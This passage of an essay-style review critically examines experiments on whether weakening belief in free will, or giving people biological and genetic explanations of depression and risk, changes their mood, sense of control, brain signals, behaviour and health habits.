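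*Disassociating the Agent From the Self*, by Seto and Hicks, used a stronger method. Participants received ten statements about free will and drew on their own lives to explain why some were true, in one group, or false, in the other. In the first main study, with 297 people, those who wrote about having little free will scored 1.18 standard deviations lower on belief in free will. They also felt more alienated from their true selves, averaging 2.59 against 2.26 on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.25), and less in touch with their motives and values (*d* = 0.33).

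In the second study, 282 people did the same exercise and then made 24 imaginary choices between keeping money and giving it to charity. Those who had written about having little free will felt that their choices were less expressive of who they really were (4.72 against 5.23, *d* = 0.35). But the groups did not differ significantly in how alienated they felt at that moment. Seto and Hicks suggest that a momentary feeling may behave differently from a general one, or that too few people in this sample felt alienated at all. The first explanation is hard to accept, because a ten-minute exercise ought to affect how people feel now more easily than how they feel in general.

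Neither study had a neutral group, so the gap may come from people who felt better after writing about their freedom. People in the low-belief exercise were also told that situations and social pressure determine most of what they do, with no mention of physics or the brain. Many then presumably recalled times when they gave in to such pressure. A person who has just written about taking a job to please her parents has good reason to feel out of touch with herself. Her feeling would be evidence about living under pressure, and a physicalist who chose her own career would not have the same reason to feel that way.

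### Control and self-efficacy

Gooding's thesis tested whether these texts reduce people's sense of control over their lives, which the surveys suggest matters more for wellbeing than belief in free will does. In one experiment, 173 Americans read either Crick's full passage against free will or the one about consciousness, then rated how much they could achieve and how far other people or circumstances limited them. The two groups' average scores were nearly the same, at 3.73 and 3.75 on a five-point scale.

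In the next experiment, with 115 people, those who read a shortened version of the argument did report less control (6.60 against 7.35 on a nine-point scale, *d* = 0.53). Gooding had changed the questions as well as the text, so it isn't clear which change mattered. One new question was how far participants believed they determined their own decisions. Crick denies something very close to this, so participants who agreed with him would have to give a low answer, and so would those who only wanted to show they had understood him. The earlier questions were about achieving goals, which a determinist can be confident of doing.

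Gooding then made a video lecture that argued for determinism without mentioning free will or the soul, hoping to make the purpose less obvious. The comparison group watched almost identical pictures with a commentary about consciousness. After Gooding excluded people who had not watched to the end, had misunderstood the argument or had failed other checks, 213 participants remained. The determinist video lowered belief in free will from about 82 to 76 on a 100-point scale. It did not significantly lower either measure of control. Self-efficacy scores were slightly higher after the determinist video, though chance could explain the difference.

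These results count against Holton's suggestion that determinist texts undermine people's confidence that they can carry out a task. They don't refute it, because belief in free will fell only slightly and the questions covered life in general. Someone might answer them confidently and still give up on a hard puzzle a few minutes later. Gooding also included a test of cheating at the end. Participants could skip a short writing task by claiming to have heard of the Moamrasilia Trust, which does not exist. Those who watched the determinist video cheated less than the others, the opposite of what Vohs and Schooler found.

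The effect of the determinist video depended heavily on how much viewers agreed with it. Those who agreed most reported less free will and less control over their actions than similar viewers of the other video. Those who disagreed most reported more free will and more self-efficacy. The argument may discourage people it convinces and provoke others into asserting their freedom. If so, an average for the whole group would hide both effects because they nearly cancel out.

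But Gooding could not assign agreement at random, and measured it after the other questions. People who already felt they had little control over their lives would find determinism easier to accept than people who felt in control, so the figures would look the same even if the video had changed nobody. Asking the same people about control before and after they watched would help separate these explanations, as long as the first set of questions did not give away the study's purpose.

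### The largest effect on mood

The most dramatic result comes from the third study by Diel and colleagues, who had already found that believers in free will report slightly better moods from day to day. They assigned 1,053 people to read a short text for or against free will and imagine that it was true. Participants then chose three of six statements to imagine applying to their own lives. For the group that read the text in favour of free will, one statement was that they could override the genetic and environmental factors that sometimes influence their behaviour. For the other group, it was that they could not. For each statement, participants described an experience that fitted it and answered the question "How did you feel after this experience?"

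On a scale from 1 (extremely bad) to 7 (extremely good), the average rating was 5.20 in the group that read material supporting free will and 3.25 in the group that read material opposing it. The standardised effect size was 1.77, which is very large for psychology. Diel and colleagues had planned the study around an effect of 0.138, about a thirteenth as large. They conclude that belief in free will causally affects how people feel.

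The design does not support that conclusion, because the two groups rated different kinds of event. Suppose Ana is in the group that reads a text in favour of free will. Asked for a time when she overcame her impulses, she remembers getting up at six to run in the snow, and says she felt very good afterwards. In the other group, she would be asked for a time when she could not overcome them, and might remember a week when she skipped every run and say she felt bad. Both answers would be true, and she could have given either before reading anything about free will. If people typically rate successes at about 5 and failures at about 3, the groups will differ by about 2 points even if the text does not affect anyone's mood, which is close to the actual gap of 1.95.

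The manipulation check doesn't show whether the text changed participants' beliefs, because the researchers asked whether free will is an illusion "based on the first text you read". The groups' answers differed greatly (*d* = 2.96), but the question measures whether people understood the text. The researchers had told participants to imagine that the text was true, and never asked whether they believed it or how they felt at that moment. According to Moynihan and colleagues, Baumeister's group had reported in 2009 that statements against free will did not seem to affect mood, but its samples were so small that it could have missed a modest effect.

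In a fairer experiment, both groups would report how they feel now, without rating any memories. A third group could recall failures of self-control without reading anything about free will. If that group felt as bad as the people who had read that free will is an illusion, the memories would explain the whole effect. Any remaining difference would come from the text, and testing people again the next morning could show whether it lasted.

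## Laboratory measures of action and the sense of agency

Psychologists have tested whether losing belief in free will affects how people prepare and monitor their actions. If it does, people might act differently without noticing. The experiments use measures such as the voltage on the scalp before a movement and shifts of a few hundredths of a second in reaction time. A participant who wants to please the researcher would find these much harder to change than answers on a questionnaire. Most of the experiments used Crick's passages, so they test a mixture of beliefs and not physicalism alone.

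### Preparing to move

For up to two seconds before a person makes a spontaneous movement, such as pressing a key whenever she likes, the voltage over the top of her head slowly becomes more negative. This change is called the readiness potential. Researchers measure it by recording the voltage through scalp electrodes during many movements, lining the recordings up by the moment of movement, and averaging them. It is weak or absent before tics and automatic movements. The early part, which ends about half a second before the movement, is larger when people are more intentionally involved in what they are doing. The later part depends more on the movement itself, such as how precise it has to be.

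The neuroscientist Benjamin Libet made the readiness potential famous in 1983. His participants watched a spot circle a clock face, moved when they felt like it, and reported where the spot had been when they first intended to move. On average, they reported the intention as occurring about 200 milliseconds before the movement, but the readiness potential had begun 300 to 800 milliseconds before the reported intention. Scientists and philosophers still disagree about whether this threatens free will.

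Davide Rigoni and three colleagues tested whether a person's opinion about free will affects the signal. They published the experiment in 2011 as *Inducing Disbelief in Free Will Alters Brain Correlates of Preconscious Motor Preparation*, and Rigoni's doctoral thesis, *Experiencing free will*, describes it in detail. Thirty people read either Crick's argument against free will or the passage about consciousness, then pressed a key 120 times, whenever they chose. Among the 29 people analysed, those who had read the argument against free will had a smaller early readiness potential, starting about 1.3 seconds before the key press. The difference was about 0.8 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval roughly 0.03 to 1.5). The groups did not differ significantly in when they said they had first intended to move.

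According to the published article, abstract beliefs "might have a much more fundamental effect than previously thought". But physicalists think every change of belief involves some change in the brain, so finding one does not show that the effect is more fundamental than one measured by a questionnaire. Whether it is more fundamental depends on what a smaller readiness potential means.

Rigoni suggests that people who doubt free will put less intentional effort into acting. The participants may simply have been paying less attention to the key. In another experiment in the thesis, people had a larger readiness potential when they attended to their intention to move than when they attended to the movement. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* describes a study in which the readiness potential was smaller before finger movements that people made without noticing while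 they counted in their heads. Participants who were still thinking about Crick's argument might have a smaller readiness potential for the same reason, whether or not they agreed with him.

The analysis also made a significant result more likely, because the researchers compared the groups in 11 successive time windows and then started the tested period where the groups began to differ. An earlier test covering all 11 windows also found a difference, so the result doesn't depend entirely on this choice. The brain's response to tones did not shrink, which suggests that the text had not dampened brain activity in general.

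*A Proposal for a Scientifically-Informed and Instrumentalist Account of Free Will* (Racine, 2017) quotes the team's explanation of how the effect might spread to everyday behaviour. People who put less effort into an action might feel less like its agent, then feel less responsible for it, and so behave more carelessly. The experiment measured none of these later steps.

### Feeling that one caused something

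When a person presses a key and hears a tone a moment later, the press and the tone seem closer together in time than they were, an effect called intentional binding. The effect is weaker when something else makes the finger move, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain, so many researchers use it as a measure of the sense of agency that doesn't require people to describe how they feel.

Lynn, Muhle-Karbe and colleagues (2014), in *Priming determinist beliefs diminishes implicit (but not explicit) components of self-agency*, measured it in 51 students, who came to the laboratory twice, a week apart. They read Crick's argument against free will on one visit and the passage about consciousness on the other. Each time they watched a clock and reported when they had pressed a key or heard a tone. In some blocks the key press produced a tone 250 milliseconds later, and in others the press or the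 tone occurred alone. Averaged over both visits, the calculation is:

- A key press seemed 26 milliseconds later when it produced a tone than when it did not.
- A tone seemed 63 milliseconds earlier when a key press produced it than when it came alone.
- Total binding: 26 + 63 = 89 milliseconds.

Binding was weaker after the argument against free will (77 milliseconds) than after the passage about consciousness (100 milliseconds; *d* = 0.25). The difference was significant (*p* = 0.048) only because the researchers used a one-tailed test, which counts just the differences in the direction they had predicted. The usual two-tailed test gives *p* = 0.097, and the evidence is weak on either test.

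The students also did a task that measured their sense of agency directly. They first learned, over 200 trials, which colour of square each of two keys produced. Then the colours sometimes changed and the squares sometimes appeared late, and the students rated how sure they were that they, and not the computer, had produced each square. Crick's argument did not change these ratings. This is unsurprising, because a determinist can tell as well as anyone else whether she or a computer made a square appear.

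If people cannot experience most of their self-model as a model, as Metzinger argues, a new belief should change their considered judgements more easily than their automatic perception of when a tone occurs. Lynn and colleagues found the opposite. Beliefs may affect automatic processes more than Metzinger's theory implies, or the change in binding may be due to chance.

The text changed the students' beliefs by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, and 11 of them believed in free will more strongly after reading the argument against it. In the other 40, binding fell from 107 to 71 milliseconds. In the 11, it rose from 76 to 97, but the rise was not statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if belief affects binding, but the researchers sorted people into these groups afterwards, using beliefs measured only at the end of each visit.

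### Stopping pain

In an earlier study, *The influence of high-level beliefs on self-regulatory engagement* (Lynn, Van Dessel and Brass, 2013), participants had a reason to act because a device heated their inner wrist to a temperature they had rated as clearly painful. A shape on a screen then indicated whether to stop the heat with a button, endure it for two seconds, or choose between the two. Before each trial, half the participants read a statement about free will, and the other half read a neutral fact, such as one about the size of an ostrich's eye.

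Forty-eight people completed the experiment, but 26 said that holding back had taken no effort. The researchers therefore analysed only the 25 who had reported enough pain, 12 of whom had read the statements against free will. When these 12 chose to stop the heat, they took 871 milliseconds to press the button, compared with 748 in the control group (*d* = 0.84). They were not significantly slower than the control group when the screen told them to press. The two groups chose to endure the heat about equally often, but the researchers had asked everyone to split their choices roughly evenly.

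The researchers think the statements made people more passive. But participants who have just read that they have no free will might also take an extra eighth of a second because they are thinking harder about how to choose. A third of the statements were fatalistic. If the delay in stopping the heat is real, those statements could have caused it, much as instructions about chance made people passive in Hiroto's experiment.

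### Reacting to mistakes

People usually respond more slowly just after making a mistake. Psychologists measure this post-error slowing with quick, repetitive tasks. In the Simon task, for example, a coloured circle appears on the left or right of a screen, and the participant presses a left or right key according to the circle's colour while ignoring its position. Many researchers interpret the slowing as a sign that people are being more careful.

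In *When errors do not matter* (2013), Rigoni, Wilquin, Brass and Burle reported that people who had read an argument against free will slowed down less after making errors, and that the effect was larger in those whose belief in free will had fallen more. They suggested that this weaker self-correction could explain why disbelief in free will seemed to make people behave irresponsibly.

In *Are post-error adjustments influenced by beliefs in free will?*, Eben, Chen and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment online with 400 students, after registering their methods and analyses. The students did the Simon task, read one of the two Crick passages, and did the task again. Those who had read the argument against free will believed in it less than the control group (by 0.28 standard deviations) and were also less dualist (by 0.33). Post-error slowing fell from 123 to 78 milliseconds over the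 session, by about the same amount in both groups. The data were about seven times more likely if the text had no effect on slowing than if it had one.

The text changed beliefs about as much as in the original experiment, so a weaker text does not explain the failure to replicate. Because it also reduced belief in dualism, the study is some of the better evidence about physicalism. Moving people slightly towards physicalism had no detectable effect on how they responded to mistakes. Unlike the original, the replication used one session instead of two a week apart. For technical reasons, Eben and colleagues also tested the whole control group first, so they did not assign people to groups at random. The group tested second was slightly faster even before reading anything. Comparing each person's slowing before and after the text reduces this problem but does not remove it.

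FORRT lists two failed replications of the 2013 experiment, but the second entry appears to be a draft of the first. In *Automatic or controlled*, a 2022 registered report, Katzir and Genschow looked for effects on other aspects of mental control and found none.

It is also unclear what post-error slowing measures. If people slow down to be careful, they should make fewer mistakes on the next trial. In the replication they made more, with error rates of 7.7 per cent after a mistake and 5.1 per cent after a correct response. They may have slowed down because the mistake distracted them, in which case a person who slowed down less would not necessarily be less careful.

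When someone presses a wrong key, the voltage over the front and middle of the head briefly becomes more negative within about a tenth of a second. This signal is called the error-related negativity. In *Why should I care?*, Rigoni, Pourtois and Brass (2014) measured it in 30 people before and after they read one of the Crick passages. The signal shrank from 11.4 to 8.5 microvolts in the 15 who read the argument against free will and hardly changed in the other 15. Yet the groups did not differ in how much they slowed down after a mistake, and their scores on the free will questionnaire did not differ significantly.

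The title suggests that people stop caring about their mistakes when they doubt free will. But a smaller signal might also be beneficial. Rigoni and colleagues note that the signal tends to be larger in people with anxiety disorders and that anxiety drugs reduce it. Reminders of religion also reduce it in people who firmly believe in God, which other researchers have taken to mean that faith makes mistakes less distressing. A smaller signal could therefore support the prediction that people become careless when they give up belief in free will, or that they become easier on themselves.

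### Giving electric shocks

In *The Influence of (Dis)belief in Free Will on Immoral Behavior*, Caspar, Vuillaume and colleagues (2017) tested whether disbelief in free will makes people treat others worse when the harm is real. They recruited 40 people in same-sex pairs. One member of each pair had 60 opportunities to give the other a painful electric shock, earning five cents per shock, and then they swapped roles. Half the pairs had first read Crick's claim that biology determines what people do.

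The researchers expected these participants to give more shocks, but they gave fewer, an average of 30.9 compared with 41.5 in the control group. The difference appeared only among women, for whom it was nearly three standard deviations. A text that usually shifts belief by a fraction of a standard deviation is unlikely to have had such a large effect on behaviour.

Part of the explanation may be that partners copied each other. In the control group, the number of shocks a person received first almost perfectly predicted how many she gave back. One woman's reluctance could therefore lower both partners' scores, but the analysis treated each person as independent, even though there were only five pairs in each group. The researchers measured beliefs several days before the reading but not afterwards, so they could not tell whether the text had changed anyone's mind. The result fits Pereboom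 and Caruso's hope that scepticism will reduce anger, but the evidence is too weak to support it much. The result does count against assuming that any effect on behaviour must be harmful.

Other experiments could also mislead if women and men react differently. *A Critical Review of Methodologies and Results in Recent Research* covered 52 papers on belief in free will and found that women, students and young people made up most of the samples.

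### Taking control away

Researchers can also reverse the procedure by reducing people's control and testing whether their beliefs about free will change. *Manipulating free will beliefs using online video games* (Tavernier, Wisniewski and Brass, 2023) describes a game in which participants played a courier who drove around Erta, a planet Nahmias had invented, and collected packages at forks in the road. One group could steer freely. A second group could steer, but invisible walls forced them towards one package. For a third group, the car followed a fixed route whatever they pressed.

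The table gives averages from the second study, which had 450 participants. Control and responsibility are scored from 1 to 7, and belief in free will from 5 to 35.

| | Free steering | Invisible walls | Fixed route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control over the car | 5.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| Felt responsibility for actions | 6.0 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Key presses in the fifth minute | 39 | 44 | 11 |
| General belief in free will | 22.3 | 22.2 | 22.4 |

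Losing control in the game made people feel less responsible and somewhat worse, but it did not change their general belief in free will. The data were about 38 times more likely if the game had no effect on that belief than if it had one. In the first study, 149 participants answered questions about Ertans instead of people, and those with less control did say that Ertans had less free will. They seem to have drawn a conclusion about the game without extending it to people in general.

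Players on the fixed route soon stopped pressing keys, while those who hit walls kept pressing because their keys still moved the car. Similarly, if the speed buttons on a treadmill stopped working, Ana would stop using them until someone repaired them, without changing her mind about free will. As Bandura's theory would suggest, what players experienced when they acted had an immediate effect on their effort. But five minutes of a game may be too short to change a lifelong belief, and someone who loses control over her life for years might come to different conclusions.

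### Samples of thirty

With 15 people in each group, a difference must reach about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. For each experiment, the next table shows the difference found and the smallest difference that would have been significant on a two-tailed test.

| Experiment | People analysed | Smallest significant difference | Difference found |
|---|---|---|---|
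| Readiness potential (2011) | 29 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Time taken to stop pain (2013) | 25 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Binding (2014) | 51, tested twice | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Brain response to mistakes (2014) | 30 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Post-error slowing, replication (2020) | 400 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Two of the four small experiments only just reached significance, and the binding experiment did so only on a one-tailed test. One such result could easily be genuine, but several together suggest that similar experiments with weaker results went unpublished, or that the researchers had some freedom in choosing what to analyse.

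If disbelief in free will reduced the readiness potential by 0.2 standard deviations, an experiment with 15 people in each group would detect the effect only about 7 per cent of the time. When it did, the estimated effect would be nearly four times the true size, or larger. Researchers would need about 400 people in each group to detect the effect reliably. No one appears to have repeated the readiness potential, binding or pain experiments with samples close to that size.

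These experiments therefore don't settle whether the belief affects the brain processes that prepare and monitor action. The evidence on behaviour is firmer, because the replication by Eben and colleagues was large enough to show that an effect on post-error slowing of more than about 0.3 standard deviations is unlikely. That agrees with the 2022 meta-analysis, *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, which found no evidence that such texts affect behaviour.

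Reading Crick for a few minutes barely changes what most people believe about free will, and larger samples would not solve that problem. Researchers could instead test people who stopped believing in free will long ago. Blackmore, for example, says she has almost entirely lost the feeling of acting with free will. If binding measures the feeling of causing one's own actions, people like her should show less binding than others of the same age. If they show just as much, they may have lost only the habit of describing their actions as free.

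## Effects of physical explanations of a person's own illness, risk or body

Crick's claim about nerve cells applies to everybody, so it gives Ana no reason to expect less of herself than of any other runner. She might react differently if a doctor told her that her low mood came from a shortage of serotonin, or if a genetic test showed that she had inherited poor stamina. Many people have received such explanations, and some researchers have given people false ones to study their reactions.

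These studies concern beliefs about the cause of one condition, not physicalism. Someone who believes in a soul may still think her depression comes from her brain, while a physicalist thinks all her moods, including the good ones, depend on her brain. The studies are still relevant because they test physical explanations that people apply to themselves, and several compare causes that seem fixed with causes that seem changeable.

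### A shortage of serotonin

Kemp, Lickel and Deacon (2014), in *Effects of a chemical imbalance causal explanation on individuals' perceptions*, gave a fake medical test to people who had experienced depression. According to their account, quoted in the Bet On It blog post *Hopeless Excuses*, a research assistant in a lab coat swabbed the inside of each person's cheek and returned ten minutes later with the result of a "Rapid Depression Test". Some participants, chosen at random, saw a bar graph with very low serotonin and heard that this imbalance had caused their depression. The others saw normal levels of every neurotransmitter and heard that a chemical imbalance was not the cause.

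The people with the supposed imbalance were more pessimistic about recovering and less confident that they could lift a bad mood on their own. They also considered drugs a more credible and effective treatment than psychotherapy. Yet they did not blame themselves any less for being depressed, which is some evidence against the idea that physical explanations free people from self-reproach.

However, the comparison group was told that their neurotransmitters were all normal, and this good news may have made them more hopeful than they were before the test. If so, the gap between the groups overstates the harm of hearing about an imbalance. Kemp and colleagues also measured expectations rather than how long anyone's depression lasted.

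General information may discourage people less than a personal test result. When 229 depressed people read an article about depression, those whose version gave biological causes found antidepressants more credible than the others did. They were no more pessimistic about recovery and no less willing to consider psychotherapy.

In 2013 Erlend Kvaale, Nick Haslam and William Gottdiener combined 28 experiments on biological and genetic explanations of psychological problems. The explanations slightly reduced blame (*g* = −0.32) but slightly increased pessimism about recovery (*g* = 0.26). *Where do “chemical imbalance” beliefs come from?* describes the same mix of benefits and drawbacks in its summary of later reviews.

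Many of the experiments on blame asked people to judge somebody else, which may be why blame fell in the meta-analysis but not among Kemp's participants. Ana can easily accept that a colleague missed a deadline because he was depressed, but if depression makes her miss one, she may still blame herself because she remembers evenings when she might have tried harder.

Some patients do report relief. Kaya, Savitskaya and Bloom (2025), in *Genetic testing for susceptibility to major depressive disorder*, describe interviews with people whose doctors had explained depression to them in biochemical terms. The patients accepted the explanation and felt less ashamed once they thought that no personal inadequacy had caused their condition. They had discussed their illness with a family physician or psychiatrist, whereas an undergraduate gave Kemp's participants a bar graph. But the interviews had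 no comparison group, and a sympathetic doctor may have relieved the patients' shame as much as the explanation did.

The belief might also affect what people do about their illness. Dolan (2026), in *How believing in a chemical imbalance keeps patients on antidepressants longer*, reports that people who attribute their depression or anxiety to a chemical imbalance take antidepressants for much longer than people who attribute it to events in their lives. They are also less likely to try stopping, even when their symptoms are mild. Despite Dolan's title, the belief may be a result of long use rather than its cause. Someone who has taken a drug for ten years has probably heard the chemical explanation many times, and may find it a good reason for having taken the drug.

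### When "biological" means "permanent"

Nothing in the idea of a chemical cause implies that it will last. People often assume that it will, and *Biology, Society, or Choice*, a study of how non-experts interpret explanations of behaviour, suggests that this assumption is what makes depressed people pessimistic. It can also make them doubt treatments that don't involve drugs. In *Recovery from recurrent depression with mindfulness-based cognitive therapy and antidepressants*, an interview study, some patients could not see how mindfulness would help with depression "if it's generated by a chemical imbalance". Their reasoning seems to be:

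1. My depression comes from the chemistry of my brain.
2. Mindfulness and talking affect the mind, not the brain.
3. So they can't treat the cause of my depression.

A physicalist should reject the second step. If physicalism is true, Ana's mood can't improve unless something physical changes, so any therapy that makes her feel better must also change her body, most plausibly her brain. The discouraging conclusion depends on a leftover dualist assumption that drugs treat the body and therapy treats the mind. People who have thought through what physicalism implies may therefore be less likely to draw that conclusion than people who have only been told that their own problem is chemical. Researchers could test this by asking participants about physicalism some weeks before giving them the fake result.

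In 2013 Matthew Lebowitz, Woo-kyoung Ahn and Susan Nolen-Hoeksema tried to change the belief that depression with biological causes is permanent. According to Kaya and colleagues, people who attributed more of their depression to genes expected it to last longer and thought recovery less likely. Lebowitz's team showed people with symptoms of depression a video about how experience and surroundings can alter the effects of genes, then had them use what they had learned in a letter to an imaginary depressed person. The video made participants more hopeful about the length of their depression and their chances of recovery, and more confident that they could manage future episodes. But writing an encouraging letter could make people sound hopeful for a while, and participants could also tell from the task which answers the researchers wanted.

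Lebowitz and Ahn (2015), in *Emphasizing Malleability in the biology of depression*, tested whether the benefit lasted. They questioned people after the video and again six weeks later. Kaya and colleagues give the test statistic *F* for each comparison, from which one can roughly estimate the effect sizes. For two groups of equal size, with *N* people altogether,

*d* ≈ 2√(*F*/*N*).

People's confidence that they could manage their depression was measured straight after the video. The analysis covered about 452 people and gave *F* = 24.9, so the effect size was about 2√(24.9/452) = 0.47. The table gives the same calculation for the other results.

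| Outcome | Straight after the video | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in managing depression | 0.47 higher | 0.42 higher |
| Pessimism about recovery | 0.31 lower | 0.25 lower |

These are moderate effects for a short video, and they hardly faded. As in the free will experiments, though, participants who connected the two sessions could have remembered which answers the researchers favoured. The later analysis included only about 250 people, and those who found the video unconvincing may have been more likely to drop out. The benefit also appeared specifically in people who already thought biology played a major part in their depression. Learning that genes don't determine depression is less useful to someone who blames hers on another cause, such as a divorce.

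In *Blue Genes?* (2018), Lebowitz and Ahn combined the video's message with a fake genetic test. People with symptoms of depression who were told they had a genetic predisposition to it were less confident of coping than people told they had none. When the researchers also explained that genes do not determine whether someone becomes depressed, the harm disappeared. This is close to a comparison that most free will research lacks, in which two groups hear that a physical cause is at work in them but only one also learns that the cause leaves room for their own efforts. Since both groups had heard about the genes, the difference between them suggests that the harm came from the idea of a fixed future.

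Believing that a condition can change may also lead to self-blame. If Ana thinks she can influence her depression and it persists, she may conclude that she isn't trying hard enough. A survey of 978 college students offers some support for this. Those who believed that depression serves a function were more optimistic about recovery, but they also held people more responsible for being depressed. Students who favoured biological causes were less hopeful and blamed people no less.

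### Malfunction or signal

Pain is a physical process, but few people take it as proof that their body is broken, because it can warn of injury. Schroder and two colleagues tested a similar account of depression in *Framing depression as a functional signal, not a disease* (2023). They showed videos to 877 people who had been depressed. One set presented depression as a disease with known biological, psychological and social risk factors, and the other presented it as a signal that something in a person's life needs attention.

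People who watched the signal videos felt less stigma about their depression, had more helpful beliefs about it, and were more confident that they could overcome it. These results supported three of the researchers' six predictions. But the two sets of videos differed in several ways. The signal videos described depression as having a purpose and also suggested that people could do something about it, and either idea might have raised viewers' confidence.

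A later series of experiments kept the physical facts the same. PsyPost's *Reimagining depression as an alarm bell rather than a broken brain* describes one in which 279 adults read about a depressed woman named Alex, whose blood test had shown low serotonin. Some read that this meant her brain was malfunctioning, and others that serotonin is supposed to fall when a person's needs go unmet, so hers was working as it should. The second group thought Alex had more control over her recovery and that her depression was less severe.

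Both groups had read that Alex's mood had a chemical cause, so the chemistry alone can't explain the difference. But they were judging a fictional woman, and Kemp's results show that people don't always excuse themselves as they excuse others. The signal account may also be wrong for many patients. Someone whose depression is unrelated to her circumstances could waste months searching for the problem that her depression is supposed to signal. PsyPost's *The surprising psychological benefits of framing depression as a functional signal* quotes a comment on Schroder's trial that some people find this account "really motivating", while others find different explanations more helpful.

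### Genetic results and the body

If Ana expects to tire early, she may stop early even if nothing has changed in her muscles or lungs. Bradley Turnwald and colleagues looked for a change in the body itself in *Learning one's genetic risk changes physiology independent of actual genetic risk* (2018). They analysed participants' DNA but assigned them results at random, so some people with a high-risk version of a gene were told they had the protective one, and vice versa.

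In the first experiment, 116 people received a result for a gene that affects how well the body copes with exercise, then ran on a treadmill. In the second, 107 people received a result for a gene linked to feeling full, then ate a meal. What people were told about their genes changed how long they ran, how hard the running felt, and measures of their breathing and circulation during exercise. It also changed how their bodies responded to food. Some of these effects were larger than the effects of the genes people actually had.

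The random assignment is a great strength because people's real genes can't account for the differences. But some of the physical measures depend on behaviour more than they seem to. A discouraged runner may push herself less, which will change her breathing. Digestive hormones are harder to influence by effort, so the meal experiment gives better evidence that the expectation affected the body in some other way.

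Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment exactly, but Vogel, Barthel and colleagues (2026) ran a similar one about stress, reported in *Effects of bogus genetic feedback on subjective and physiological responses*. Seventy-six people gave a cheek swab and came back some days later for the result of a DNA test that was never run. One group heard that they were genetically prone to stress, and that people like them release more stress hormones and have a faster heartbeat under pressure. A second group heard that they had a low risk of this. A third heard that they had a low risk of this but a high risk of type 2 diabetes.

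Everyone then did a mock job interview in front of two unresponsive judges and counted backwards from 2,043 in steps of 17 for five minutes. This made people tense and raised their heart rate, blood pressure and cortisol, a stress hormone, but none of the physical responses differed significantly by genetic result. The people who supposedly had stress-prone genes were more worried about their test, scoring 2.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.4 in the low-risk group and 1.9 in the diabetes group.

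The evidence that they found the experience more stressful is mixed. They were more restless than the low-risk group just after hearing the result but not after the interview, when they were more restless than the diabetes group. Both gaps were about 0.7 standard deviations. A real effect on recovery from stress should have shown up against both comparison groups. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on heart rate or cortisol. It therefore doesn't refute the findings of Turnwald and colleagues, who studied different parts of the body, but it does count against assuming that any belief about one's genes will change the body to match.

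The diabetes group addresses a weakness of Kemp's experiment, in which only one group got bad news. These participants believed they had a higher risk of diabetes, yet they were not significantly more worried than people who got no bad news. Vogel and colleagues suggest that the news may not have been bad enough. Another possibility is that their report described a risk they could reduce, since it included advice about a low-sugar diet, while the people told they had stress-prone genes got no such advice.

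According to *Impacts of Learning One's Own Genetic Susceptibility to Mental Disorders*, people who learn that they have a high genetic risk of depression may also remember their past symptoms as more serious than they were, because they think of genes as unchangeable and as defining who they are. Vogel and colleagues asked people about their stress over the previous three months, once before they received their genetic result and once after, and did not find a similar distortion.

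### Genetic results and habits

People expect genetic information to change their behaviour, but experiments provide much less evidence that it does. Kaya and colleagues cite a survey in which about 86 per cent of respondents said that a high genetic risk of depression would motivate them to seek psychological help, and 83 per cent said they would find ways to reduce stress. *The impact of communicating genetic risks of disease on risk-reducing health behaviour* combined six studies of physical activity with 1,704 participants. People who received a genetic risk estimate were no more active than those who did not (a difference of −0.03 standard deviations, confidence interval −0.14 to 0.07).

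Five of those six studies relied on participants' own reports of their exercise. *Lifestyle Advice Combined with Personalized Estimates of Genetic or Phenotypic Risk* measured exercise objectively. Its 569 middle-aged participants in the east of England all received advice about healthy living, and some also received an estimate of their genetic risk of diabetes. Eight weeks later, the estimate had made no significant difference to how active they were.

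These results are evidence about fatalism as well as motivation. If learning about a genetic risk led many people to conclude that exercise was useless, their activity should have fallen, and the six studies together make an average fall of more than about a seventh of a standard deviation unlikely. Some people could still have given up while others tried harder, which would not show in the average. Turnwald's participants ran on a treadmill shortly after hearing about a gene for exercise, when the result was fresh in their minds. Two months after receiving a diabetes estimate, a person still has her usual reasons for walking or driving to work, and may not think about her genes at all.

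Real genetic test results do not seem to make most people depressed. 23andMe (2025), which sells genetic tests, found no clinically meaningful difference in anxiety or depression between customers who looked at a report on their genetic risk of depression and those who did not. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and customers chose whether to look, so those who expected to take the news badly could have avoided the report.

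Results about dementia may be more harmful, since people can do far less about it. In *Impact of awareness of genetic status on cognitive, behavioral, and neuropsychiatric outcomes*, people with a gene for frontotemporal dementia declined faster on two measures of verbal memory if they knew they had the gene. Vogel and colleagues mention a similar finding about a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. Carriers who knew they had it did worse on memory tests than carriers who didn't know. Expecting to forget things could make people anxious during a memory test or less persistent in trying to remember. But people weren't randomly assigned to learn their status. Someone who has begun to forget names has a strong reason to ask for a genetic test, and would probably have declined faster anyway.

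### Looking after a machine

Some of the evidence that dualists take less care of their health comes from experiments that Matthias Forstmann, Pascal Burgmer and Thomas Mussweiler reported in 2012. They briefly encouraged some people to think of mind and body as separate, and others to think of them as one physical thing. Those encouraged towards dualism reported less healthy habits and viewed healthy habits less favourably than the others did, and some later chose less healthy food. Thinking about health also changed what people said about dualism, which suggests that opinions about it are quite easy to change.

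Burgmer and Forstmann found the link between dualism and poorer health habits again in 2018, in surveys and outside the laboratory, but other researchers have not always found it. St Quinton and Crescioni (2024), in *Free to be Healthy?*, asked young adults about six health habits and gave them the Free Will Inventory. In two studies with 546 people in total, neither dualism nor determinism correlated significantly with any of the habits. The flaws in the inventory's dualism scale might hide a weak link, but if physicalism had a large effect on people's health, some correlation should have appeared.

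Belief in free will, however, correlated strongly with most of the habits. In the second and third studies, participants reported their habits four weeks after they answered the questions about free will.

| Habit | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical activity | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Low-fat diet | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Drinking too much alcohol | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
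| Smoking | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.26 |
| Unhealthy snacks | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

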